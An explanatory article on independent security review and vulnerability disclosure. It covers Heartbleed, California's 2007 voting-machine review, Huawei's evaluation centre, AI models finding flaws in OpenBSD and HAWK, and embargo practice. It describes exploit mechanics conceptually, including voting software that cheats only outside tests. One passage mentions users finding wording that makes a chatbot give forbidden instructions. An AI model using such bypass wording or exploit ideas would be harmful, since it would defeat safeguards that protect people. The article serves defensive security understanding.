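# Independent security review and vulnerability disclosure for critical infrastructure software and AI systems

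## What a vulnerability is and why outsiders look for it

Independent security review is the examination of a computer system by people who neither built it nor answer to those who did. In vulnerability disclosure, these reviewers report a flaw they have found, someone repairs the system, and the public eventually learns about the flaw. Both practices developed around ordinary software, including the software that runs power grids, hospitals, banks and elections. Researchers and companies now apply them to AI systems too, with mixed success.

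A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can use to make it do what its security rules forbid. The weakness can be very small, and one of the best known was a single missing check on a number.

### The life of one flaw

OpenSSL is a free library of code that web servers use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011 its maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project, often unpaid) added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. The code never compared the stated length with the message's actual length.

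So someone could send a single byte, state its length as 64,000, and receive that byte followed by roughly 64,000 bytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the server's private encryption keys. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the failure as a chain in which the missing check lets a wrong size through, the wrong size makes the copying run past the end of the message, and the overrun exposes data. The fix adds the missing check at the start of the chain, requiring that 1 + 2 + payload + 16 be no greater than the length of the record received. The 1 is a byte for the message type, the 2 is for the bytes that hold the stated length, and the 16 is padding.

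An exploit is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Here it was little more than a badly formed request.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs what happened next. OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently on 2 April. On 7 April OpenSSL (2014) published an advisory and a corrected version.

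Until that day, Heartbleed was a zero-day, though people use the word in several ways. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only flaws that attackers used before a fix was public, and reports 90 in 2025. The AI company Anthropic uses the word for flaws that the software's developers did not know about. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids it. For disclosure, the useful meaning is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, whether or not attackers are using it.

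Once a fix exists, the people and organisations that run the software have to install it. All but five of the 100 most popular websites had done so within a day, but two months later, 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million still had not. Operators also needed new keys and new certificates, because an attacker might already have taken a site's private key. Many sites that installed the fix did not replace both. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those gained nothing because they kept the old key.

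Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic from four sites and found no trace of attacks before the announcement. Afterwards they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the earliest within 24 hours. Attackers learn where to look from a published fix, so any user who is slow to install it is worse off than before.

### High-stakes settings

A hospital or an electricity network often can't restart its systems in the middle of a working day, as a popular website can. When those systems fail, the people who suffer are patients and households who had no part in choosing the software. The equipment may stay in service for decades, sometimes long after the vendor (the company that makes and supplies it) has lost interest in its code. Installing an update may require taking a machine out of use and, if a regulator has certified the device, certifying it again.

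MongoDB (2025) found a serious vulnerability in its own database server software on 12 December 2025 and had repaired most of the copies it hosts for customers by 17 December. It gave customers who had chosen fixed maintenance windows a day's notice and repaired their copies on the 18th. Customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the fix themselves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MongoDB security advisory (AV25-862)* (2025) reports that on 29 December, 17 days after the discovery, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were exploiting. An operator who can stop a system only at its annual shutdown cannot install fixes that quickly.

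### The three layers of an AI system

An AI system consists of the surrounding software, the stored model and the model's behaviour. It also poses different difficulties, because only the surrounding software resembles ordinary code. That software includes the website, the login system, the servers and any tools the model can use. A missing length check there is the same mistake as in OpenSSL and needs the same kind of fix.

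The stored model is a file of numbers, often billions, that training produced. No programmer wrote those numbers, and a reviewer can't find a faulty one by reading through them. The usual security worries are that somebody will copy the file, or tamper with it or the training data.

A model's behaviour is what it does with a particular input. Suppose a user finds wording that gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer has forbidden. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer can only train the model further or put a filter in front of it, and a slightly different wording might still work.

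AI systems can behave wrongly in many ways without a break-in, so people who work on them often use a wider term than "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This includes vulnerabilities, as well as cases such as a medical chatbot giving a wrong dose to a patient who asked an honest question. Such flaws need their own reporting arrangements.

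### Why vendors and buyers miss flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. He borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who assume even odds of getting a good car will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left on the market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

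Software buyers are in much the same position. A hospital comparing two infusion pumps can see the price and the screen but not whether the code checks the length of its inputs, so it won't pay extra for a vendor whose code does. A vendor that reaches the market early also tends to keep it, which is why Anderson regards the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in many markets.

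Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the analogy because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas it argues that software vendors know as little about their software's security as their customers do. The post mentions a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. It concedes that the survey doesn't settle the dispute. The objection seems plausible, but it strengthens the case for outside review. If vendors don't know how secure their software is, even their honest statements are weak evidence, and someone has to examine the software itself.

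Losses also tend to fall on people other than those who could prevent them. Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became an epidemic. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on the internet to air pollution, because the machines' owners do not bear the full consequences. Outside review only partly helps. Publishing a flaw can embarrass a vendor and warn a buyer, but it doesn't make the vendor pay for the damage, as liability rules can.

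Developers also have blind spots, because they check their own code with the assumptions they had when they wrote it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, warns vendors that internal testing alone may not find everything. Insiders do find serious flaws, as MongoDB's engineers did, but the flaw they found affected every release line from 3.6 to 8.2, so it had already got past many internal checks. For AI systems, Longpre and colleagues add that developers can't anticipate every setting in which people will use a model, and that outsiders bring knowledge of those settings.

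Anderson also argues statistically that a defender who tests far more than an attacker will probably still miss the bug the attacker finds. Imagine a product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes on average a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10,000,000 hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a hundred. Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own rates and overstates the defender's chances.

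This arithmetic assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that testers search at random. On those assumptions, outside reviewers would help little, because a few thousand more hours would barely change the total. Heartbleed suggests the assumptions are wrong, since it went unnoticed for two years and then two teams found it within a fortnight. If people tend to look in the same places, outside reviewers can contribute far more than their extra hours would suggest by looking where the builders didn't. They can also find bugs before attackers do by looking where attackers look. Anderson also allows for some ways around the arithmetic, such as a change of compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once.

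Security engineers have distrusted secrecy as a defense since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about it in 1883. Even if a vendor keeps its source code secret, attackers can steal it or take the shipped program apart. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which the intruders could use to find new vulnerabilities. Attackers' willingness to steal code implies that secrecy slows them down a little. But ordinary users won't steal code or take programs apart, so they learn about flaws only when somebody tells them. OpenBSD, a project that builds a free operating system, complains that many vendors try to hide flaws from their users while attackers quickly share the same information.

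### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a good test of these arguments because most of them don't apply to it. The system is free, its code is public, and its developers care about security above almost everything else. They say a team of six to twelve people has been auditing it file by file since the summer of 1996, with different people rereading the same code. The team still missed a flaw introduced in 1998.

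*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found a flaw in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can report what has arrived. An option called selective acknowledgement lets the receiver report separate ranges, so the sender resends only the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of those gaps. When a report came in, the code checked that the end of the range was plausible but did not check the start.

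On its own that was harmless, but there was another mistake further on in the code. If a single report made the code delete the only gap on the list and add a new one, the code would try to attach the new entry to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. This looked impossible, because the range in the report would have to start at or below the beginning of the gap and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far.

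An attacker could meet this seemingly impossible condition because of how OpenBSD compared TCP sequence numbers, which have 32 bits and wrap round to zero after the largest value. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. This works only if the two are within 2^31 (about 2.1 billion) of each other, as real sequence numbers always are. Because of the missing check, an attacker could put the start of the range about 2^31 away from the real numbers. Both comparisons then gave the wrong sign, so the condition was met.

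Each step looks fine to a reader who shares the programmer's assumption that the numbers will be close together, and for years every reader apparently did. The search took about a thousand runs of the model and cost under $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

OpenBSD (2026) issued a fix for the flaw on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that the fix took three lines, that the project labelled it a reliability fix, and that probably nobody ever used the flaw in an attack. The flaw could only crash a machine, which is a nuisance on a laptop but more serious on a firewall in front of a control room, which a stranger could crash repeatedly. Blind spots, rather than bad incentives or secrecy, can explain why people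 who were looking for flaws missed this one for 27 years.

### What outside review costs

Finding vulnerabilities often takes fewer resources than checking and fixing them. Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 running an AI model several hundred times over FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and found a flaw that human reviewers and automated testing had missed for 16 years. Anthropic then had to pay contractors to check reports by hand before sending them to maintainers, who had to write the fixes. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

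False alarms take up the same scarce hours. They are rare for memory errors, because a standard tool can confirm that the program read or wrote where it shouldn't. Anthropic sent 112 such reports to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them proved real. There is no equally clear test for flaws in a program's logic or an AI model's behaviour. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* quotes the lawyer Andrew Tannenbaum, who expects "a lot of noise" and worries that security teams will exhaust themselves.

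Testing can also do damage. Some scans for Heartbleed crashed a type of Hewlett-Packard device used to manage servers remotely, which is a reason to be cautious about scanning a hospital's systems.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor or maintainer about the flaw privately and publishes later. CISA warns that the more people are told before publication, the more likely the information is to leak. But telling only a few people can leave major vendors uninformed. CloudFlare, Akamai and Facebook knew about Heartbleed before it was announced, while Cisco and Juniper, whose equipment carries much of the internet's traffic, did not.

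Misplaced confidence is the easiest harm to overlook. The scanner that Durumeric and colleagues built to look for Heartbleed had a bug that made it record a server as safe if the test timed out. They estimate that it gave a false all-clear between 6.5% and 10.5% of the time.

Financial incentives can produce the same result without any bug. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, the vendor pays the evaluator, so it has a reason to pick the one who asks the fewest questions. Under the Orange Book, an earlier American scheme, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Anderson writes that the Common Criteria approach did not prove satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on, though one would expect to find failures in disputed cases. He also thinks a certificate can leave a user worse off than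 no review at all. Someone fighting a forged digital signature would want the court to order the release of the product's full documentation, and a judge may be less willing to order this if the product has an official certificate.

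## How an independent security review is carried out

In a commissioned review, a client pays a team to examine a particular system for a fixed time and report on it. A bug bounty, by contrast, is a standing offer to anyone who finds a flaw. The client and the team first agree on the review's scope, the threat model and the team's access. The team then tests the system and drafts a report, the vendor fixes what it can, the team retests, and someone publishes the result. California's 2007 review of its voting machines left an unusually full public record of this process, including what people skipped when time ran out.

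### Scope, threat model and access

The scope of a review determines which products and versions the team examines. Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, asked the University of California to examine voting systems "from top to bottom". According to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2007), the review covered the touchscreens and ballot scanners in polling places and the office software that prepared ballots and added up votes. It did not cover how each county stored its machines or checked its results, and that omission later became the main point of dispute.

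A threat model lists the attackers a system should withstand, what they know, and what they can access. Shamos (2006) argued in *Voting Security Review* that it makes no sense to call a system "secure" without one. In *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues describe the threat model California gave its red teams, who play the attackers. It assumed that insiders could access every component, while outsiders such as voters and poll workers had limited physical access. It also assumed that both groups knew everything about the system, including its source code, because documents leak and a patient attacker learns a lot over the years. Abbott, Davis and colleagues (2007) assumed no constraints on attackers when they attacked Hart InterCivic's machines.

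Access ranges from what any stranger has, through partial access such as manuals or a test account, to the full source code. Testing from outside reproduces a stranger's starting position, but the team spends paid hours discovering things the vendor could have explained in an afternoon. Full access is usually better value when time is short. (Auditors of AI developers bargain over similar choices.)

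The Californian reviewers had the source code, but other material came late or not at all. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier quotes Matt Bishop, who led the red teams, as saying that some documents arrived only on 13 July, a week before the work had to end. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007) write in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* that they lacked the tools to compile the whole system, so they couldn't confirm that the code they read was the code inside the machines.

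### How reviewers look for flaws

Reading code is the most flexible method and the slowest. Blaze and colleagues estimate a pace of about 100 lines an hour under ideal conditions. Sequoia's system had over 800,000 lines, so one full reading would have taken at least 8,000 hours. The eight reviewers had the code from 7 June to 20 July, or roughly 2,000 hours in total if they worked forty-hour weeks and spent all their time reading.

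The reviewers of Sequoia's voting software chose the parts that mattered most for security. After finding several related flaws in one place, they moved on, because they reasoned that an attacker with three ways to change votes is about as dangerous as one with thirty. They also ran a static analysis tool, a program that scans source code for suspicious patterns. Such tools raise many false alarms and don't support every programming language, and Sequoia's programmers had used at least eight languages.

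Fuzzing means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It takes little effort and suits mistakes like the one behind Heartbleed, but it catches only failures that can be detected automatically. It would not have revealed a serious flaw in Sequoia's voting machines, because they were working as designed. Sequoia had apparently built the same secret encryption keys into all the equipment it shipped, so anyone who got hold of one machine, inside California or elsewhere, could extract the keys that protected elections in every Californian county using the system.

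In penetration testing, the team attacks the running system as an intruder would. This can show whether a weakness leads to real harm, and it also tests locks, seals and settings that don't appear in the code. Vigna and colleagues attacked Sequoia's voting machines from 12 June to 10 July. They built a memory cartridge that silently replaced a machine's software when an official loaded it. They also wrote replacement software that could recognise the official accuracy test held before an election, so it could count correctly during the test and miscount on election day.

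A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification on every possible input. Testing can't give that guarantee, since testers try only some of the inputs. But the proof covers only what the specification covers. An engineer could prove that a voting machine adds up votes correctly, and the machine might still accept forged software. Because formal proofs take so much labour, engineers long used them mostly for small, critical components.

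### From draft report to publication

The team sends a draft report to the client and usually to the vendor, who can correct errors and may ask for softer wording. A useful draft includes the severity of each flaw and the steps to reproduce it. After the vendor fixes the flaws, the team tests again, because a fix may fail or may block only the exact attack described in the report.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in England that examines the Chinese company's telecoms equipment, found critical flaws in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* traces them to particularly poor code for handling messages from users. Huawei rewrote some of that code, and the centre then examined the new version for further flaws.

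California's schedule left no time for repairs, because state law required six months' notice before a withdrawal of approval could affect an election, and the state had moved its presidential primary forward to 5 February 2008. Bowen released the red team reports in late July and held a public hearing on 30 July. The source code reports came out on 2 August, and she announced her decision late the next day, 15 minutes before the deadline according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*. Blaze and colleagues kept file names and line numbers in a confidential annex, so that the public could read the findings without getting a guide to the attacks.

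### What California found and decided

California's top-to-bottom review of its voting systems involved 42 researchers, according to Blaze in *California voting systems code review now released*. David Wagner of UC Berkeley led the source code and document reviews, and Bishop of UC Davis led the red teams and the tests of whether disabled voters could use the machines (Wagner, *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*). One red team tested both the Diebold and Hart systems, and another tested the Sequoia system.

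The review initially covered eight systems, but only those three got a full examination that summer. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* explains that vendors withheld four others because they did not expect counties to use them after 2007. A fourth company, ES&S, missed the deadline to deliver its InkaVote Plus system, which Los Angeles County used.

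All three voting systems did badly. Blaze and colleagues found that none of the software mechanisms Sequoia's system used to send results or update software was reliably protected against tampering. A poll worker carrying a results cartridge back to the county office could change the votes on it. *California source code study results* (Rubin, 2007) quotes the finding of the team that reviewed Diebold's system that design flaws had led directly to vulnerabilities that could affect election outcomes. The team that reviewed Hart's system warned that many attacks on it would be extremely hard to detect and correct. Schneier quotes another reviewer, Ed Felten, who was struck by how often the three companies had made the same mistakes, such as using encryption keys that nobody could change.

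Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately reapproved them with conditions. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and, on election day, for disabled voters, with one machine per polling place. They also had to hand-count every ballot cast on those machines. Bowen required tighter security and auditing for Hart's touchscreens but did not limit their number. Government Technology reported that the ruling most affected 21 of the state's 58 counties. InkaVote Plus lost its approval because ES&S had not cooperated, and regained it conditionally in January 2008 after a separate review.

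The vendors objected strongly. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) called the exercise an unrealistic worst case and compared it to robbing a bank after someone has removed the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. The company argued that in a real election, seals would reveal tampering, officials would test some machines under election-day conditions, and the paper record that each voter sees would expose a false count. Hart InterCivic (2007) complained that the red team had ignored its safeguards, saying an attacker would have to alter three separately stored copies of each vote as well as the paper record. *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review* (Harmon, 2007) reports similar complaints from Diebold and from county officials, one of whom said the review had "more to do with headlines" than with science.

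The vendors were right that the review could not show how likely a stolen election was. Blaze and colleagues had not examined county procedures and acknowledged that the practical danger depended on them. The complaint about unlimited access is weaker, because the same reviewers judged that a sophisticated attacker could probably repeat their attacks without the source code. The red team did consider seals. Vigna and colleagues easily got past the ones that Sequoia's own representatives had fitted, although Sequoia maintained that nobody could remove a seal without leaving a trace.

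Bowen's conditions were partly in line with the vendors' case. They required seals, clean reinstallation of software, a ban on wireless connections and more auditing, but no changes to the design of the code. The hand count was probably the most valuable condition, since it can produce the right result even if someone has corrupted the software, as long as voters have checked their paper records.

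Schneier worried about the schedule for a different reason. Reviewers found serious flaws in about a month because these machines were so poor, but the vendor of a somewhat better machine might pass just by delivering its code late. Bowen at least penalized outright refusal by withdrawing approval from InkaVote Plus.

### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

A vendor can influence a review by picking the reviewer, controlling the money or deciding what the public sees. In California, the state chose the reviewers through the university and drew the order of testing by lot in public. It estimated that the review would cost $1.8 million, compared with about $450 million spent or set aside for voting equipment in the preceding years. The plan split the cost of reviewing each system, about $262,000, equally between its vendor and federal funds. Paying gave vendors little leverage, because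 the state could order a review at any time and make them pay for it.

The Huawei centre looks much less independent on paper, because Huawei owns it and agrees its budget. The minister Oliver Dowden, quoted in Verdict, said this ownership protects Huawei's intellectual property. To balance this, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsors the staff's security clearances and decides which products they examine. The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, checking matters such as budgets and hiring but not the quality of the technical work.

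Although Huawei owned the evaluation centre, HCSEC, the centre's Oversight Board still criticised the company severely. The board's *1st Annual Report* (2015) judged that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", but its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" of this. Its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) found no material progress, and the 2021 report found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020, although Huawei had repaired the individual vulnerabilities that the centre reported.

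Practical problems could still hinder the centre's work. In 2020, six of the nine pieces of hardware it requested arrived after the agreed date, though the Board thought the delay had done no harm. The Board was more worried about a contractual matter that limited the NCSC's choice of products that year.

Publication then stopped, apparently by government decision. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government later ended the committee's examinations. Even a reviewer independent of the vendor can therefore depend on a client that doesn't want the findings published.

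### Standing review schemes

Most reviews are more routine than these two. The institutions that carry them out differ in how much of a system they examine and how much they tell the public.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Who chooses and pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security firm | Whatever the contract covers | Usually the vendor, sometimes a buyer or regulator | Often nothing, or a summary |
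| Open Source Technology Improvement Fund | Open-source projects, through firms it hires | Donors pay and the fund arranges the review | Normally the report, after repairs |
| Common Criteria laboratory | A product, against a written set of security claims | The vendor | The claims and a certification report |
| FIPS 140 laboratory | The component that performs encryption | The vendor | A certificate and a description of the component |
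| US Food and Drug Administration, section 524B | The manufacturer's security evidence | The law requires it and the manufacturer prepares the evidence | The decision, but little of the evidence |
| Huawei centre | Huawei telecoms equipment, with source code | The NCSC chooses and Huawei pays | Annual findings, until 2021 |

A commercial firm can publish much of its review if its client wants it to. The California Secretary of State's *Summary of Results from California Testing* (2008) describes a later review by Freeman Craft McGregor Group, which wrote public reports and put the sensitive details in confidential ones. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a US non-profit, makes publication the norm. It also secures funding for reviews, which unpaid maintainers can rarely afford themselves.

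One problem with certification is that vendors pick their own evaluators. Another is that certificates cover less than buyers may suppose. A Common Criteria laboratory checks a product against stated claims, so a threat missing from those claims can go untested. FIPS 140, the US and Canadian government standard for encryption components, also left a gap. OpenSSL had a component certified under it when the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed, but the faulty heartbeat code was outside that component. A server could therefore use certified encryption and still leak its keys.

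Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to new medical devices that can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, a list of the device's software components and evidence that they have designed it securely. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly assess these submissions and do not routinely attack the device themselves. The FDA can keep an unsatisfactory device off the market, which a commercial reviewer cannot do. The section generally does not cover equipment already installed in hospitals unless the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new approval.

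### What a clean report can prove

A clean report is evidence that one team, with a given amount of access and time, found nothing serious in one version of a system. The strength of that evidence depends on the team. In 2006 the firm Pacific Design Engineering examined Sequoia's system for Alameda County, which had already bought it. The firm listed some weaknesses but called the system "inherently secure", partly because the polling-place machines ran a private operating system that outsiders could not obtain and study. A year later, Vigna and colleagues found that this operating system's simple memory layout made their attack easier.

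Reviewers also need source code that matches the program in the shipped product, because otherwise their findings may not apply to the product. The NCSC therefore asked Huawei to show that its source code matched the programs it shipped, and in 2020 Huawei did so for eight product builds.

Even good reviewers miss many flaws. Blaze and colleagues write that a manual review that found half the problems in a piece of code would be doing very well by industry standards. If two teams review the same code separately, their results can be used to estimate how many flaws remain through capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, puts them back, and later catches a second batch. If a third of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a third of all the fish.

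For software, let the first team find n1 flaws, the second n2, and let m be the number that both found. The second team found a share m / n1 of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all N flaws, then n2 / N = m / n1, and so

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the two teams find 40 and 30 flaws, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 10 = 120 flaws. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different flaws, which leaves about 60 unseen. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 240 with 5 flaws in common and 80 with 15.

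The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Real reviewers tend to share training, tools and habits, so they find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws that every team finds and 200 hard ones, of which each team finds a tenth at random. Two teams would each report 40 flaws, and on average 22 of these would overlap (the 20 easy ones and 2 hard ones). The formula would then estimate a total of 40 × 40 / 22, or about 73 flaws, when there are 220. Since the teams would have found 58 different flaws between them, they would estimate that they had missed about 15 when they had missed 162.

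Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error, because their findings overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. California's teams shared leads, which probably helped them find more flaws but made their results unsuitable for this calculation. If two teams both find nothing, the formula gives no estimate.

Many experts recently missed a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, which publishes the designs so that anyone can try to break them. It passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

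Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody had settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. The model found one. Several copies were working together, and one had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

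For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the finding on 28 July, when it was also posted to NIST's public mailing list.

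The competition exposed the weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed it, as the organisers intended. But two years without a successful attack had been weaker evidence of security than it seemed, even though the design was public and specialists had reviewed it. AI reviewers probably share blind spots too, so a client who runs one model twice shouldn't count the runs as the work of two independent teams.

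## How a flaw is reported, fixed and published

A reviewer who finds a flaw in someone else's product usually can't fix it, because only the vendor or maintainer controls the official code and the updates users receive. The reviewer has to report the details to the vendor or maintainer and wait for a fix.

Two international standards describe the vendor's part in handling a flaw. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, from receiving reports to publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of checking a report, developing a fix and releasing it. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which CERT/CC first published in 2017, also covers the finder, the people who must install the fix, and the coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and affected parties.

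### From first contact to installation

The finder of a flaw first needs to know where to report it. Many organisations publish a disclosure policy that gives an address for reports and explains which systems outsiders may test. Since 2022 an internet standard has also defined security.txt, a short file kept at a fixed address on a website. The file must give a contact and an expiry date, because contact details can become outdated. It can also link to an encryption key so that only the security team can read the report. Where there is no policy or file, finders write to customer support, which may not understand the message, or to the legal department, which may take it for a threat. The CERT/CC guide recommends that each side presume the other means well. If nobody answers, the finder can ask a coordinator to try contacting the organisation.

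A useful report names the product and the exact version, explains what an attacker could do, and gives steps for reproducing the flaw. It often includes a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw. It should also tell the vendor who else knows and when the finder plans to publish. If a report leaves out the version or describes a crash without explaining how to cause it, the vendor loses days asking questions.

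The vendor should acknowledge the report quickly, even if it can't yet tell whether the flaw is real. A finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the vendor is working on the flaw or has missed the report, and may decide to publish. Replying promptly has become harder as AI tools increase the number of reports. Anthropic sends open-source projects reports of large numbers of flaws found by its models. By November, it had received replies about roughly seven in ten of those flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

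The vendor's engineers then try to reproduce the flaw on their own machines. They also look for the underlying cause, the affected versions and other places with the same mistake. Sometimes they use a different configuration, see nothing wrong and close the report. In other cases they confirm the flaw but put it aside because nobody has shown how to exploit it, as the maintainers of the programming language PHP did in 2024.

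Writing the fix can take an hour or many months. It helps if the finder tests it before release to confirm that it works. A thorough fix may break programs that rely on the old behaviour. Open-source maintainers normally discuss and store their changes in public, so if they handle a security fix the usual way, an attacker can read it before any user can install it.

When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and usually carries a CVE identifier from the shared list of published vulnerabilities. A good advisory also helps people who can't update at once. In its October 2026 advisory, PHP gave settings that would reduce the danger and warned that none of them made an installation safe (*News Archive*, 2026). Some maintainers release a fix with no advisory, so operators have no reason to install it before the next routine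 update. The hour of release also affects who has to work overnight. PHP released its fix at 14:00 UTC, during the working day in Europe and much of America but at 11 p.m. in Japan, where engineers worked until morning.

Finally, somebody has to install the fix. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 live websites after that release. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% of sites showed a fixed version within two days. On four cloud services where each owner installs updates, 13% did within two days and 23% within two weeks. These are minimum figures, because some systems receive a fix without a change to the version number they display.

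IPinfo also tracked 643 American university web addresses when Google's Chrome browser was about to stop trusting a certificate that most of them used. The share using it fell from 88% to 9% in a week. Owners apparently act faster when missing a deadline will break their site than when a fix becomes available.

### One flaw in many products

The process gets much harder when a flaw affects many vendors, either because they built on the same component or because they separately followed the same faulty design. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source code that runs before a computer's operating system starts. Nearly every maker of such firmware builds on EDK II, so a fix has to pass from the project to the firmware companies, then to the computer makers, and then to whoever maintains the machines.

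The finder or a coordinator normally tells the component's maintainers first, since only they can write the fix that everyone will share. Companies that package the component for users are usually told next, so that they can have updates ready when the flaw is published. There is a good case for telling operators of critical services third. A hospital with a day's warning could bring in staff and postpone work that depends on the affected system.

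Before the details go out, the recipients agree to an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw secret. They need to settle the exact hour it ends, whom each of them may tell, whether they may protect their own systems early, and what they will do if the details leak. Many groups mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from 1999. Red means that only the named recipients may know. Amber lets a recipient tell colleagues and clients who need the information, green allows sharing with a wider trusted community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* stresses that the labels have no legal force and work only because the participants want them to. The main penalty for a leak is probably exclusion from the next embargo.

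The risk of a leak, which CISA warns about, grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking before the agreed date, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 10% for 10 recipients, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100. The real risk may well be higher, because recipients tell colleagues and contractors who are not on the list, and because each recipient's chance of leaking grows with the length of the embargo. Still, large groups can keep a secret for a long time. According to Hackaday, the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, lasted almost six months and broke down only six days before its planned end.

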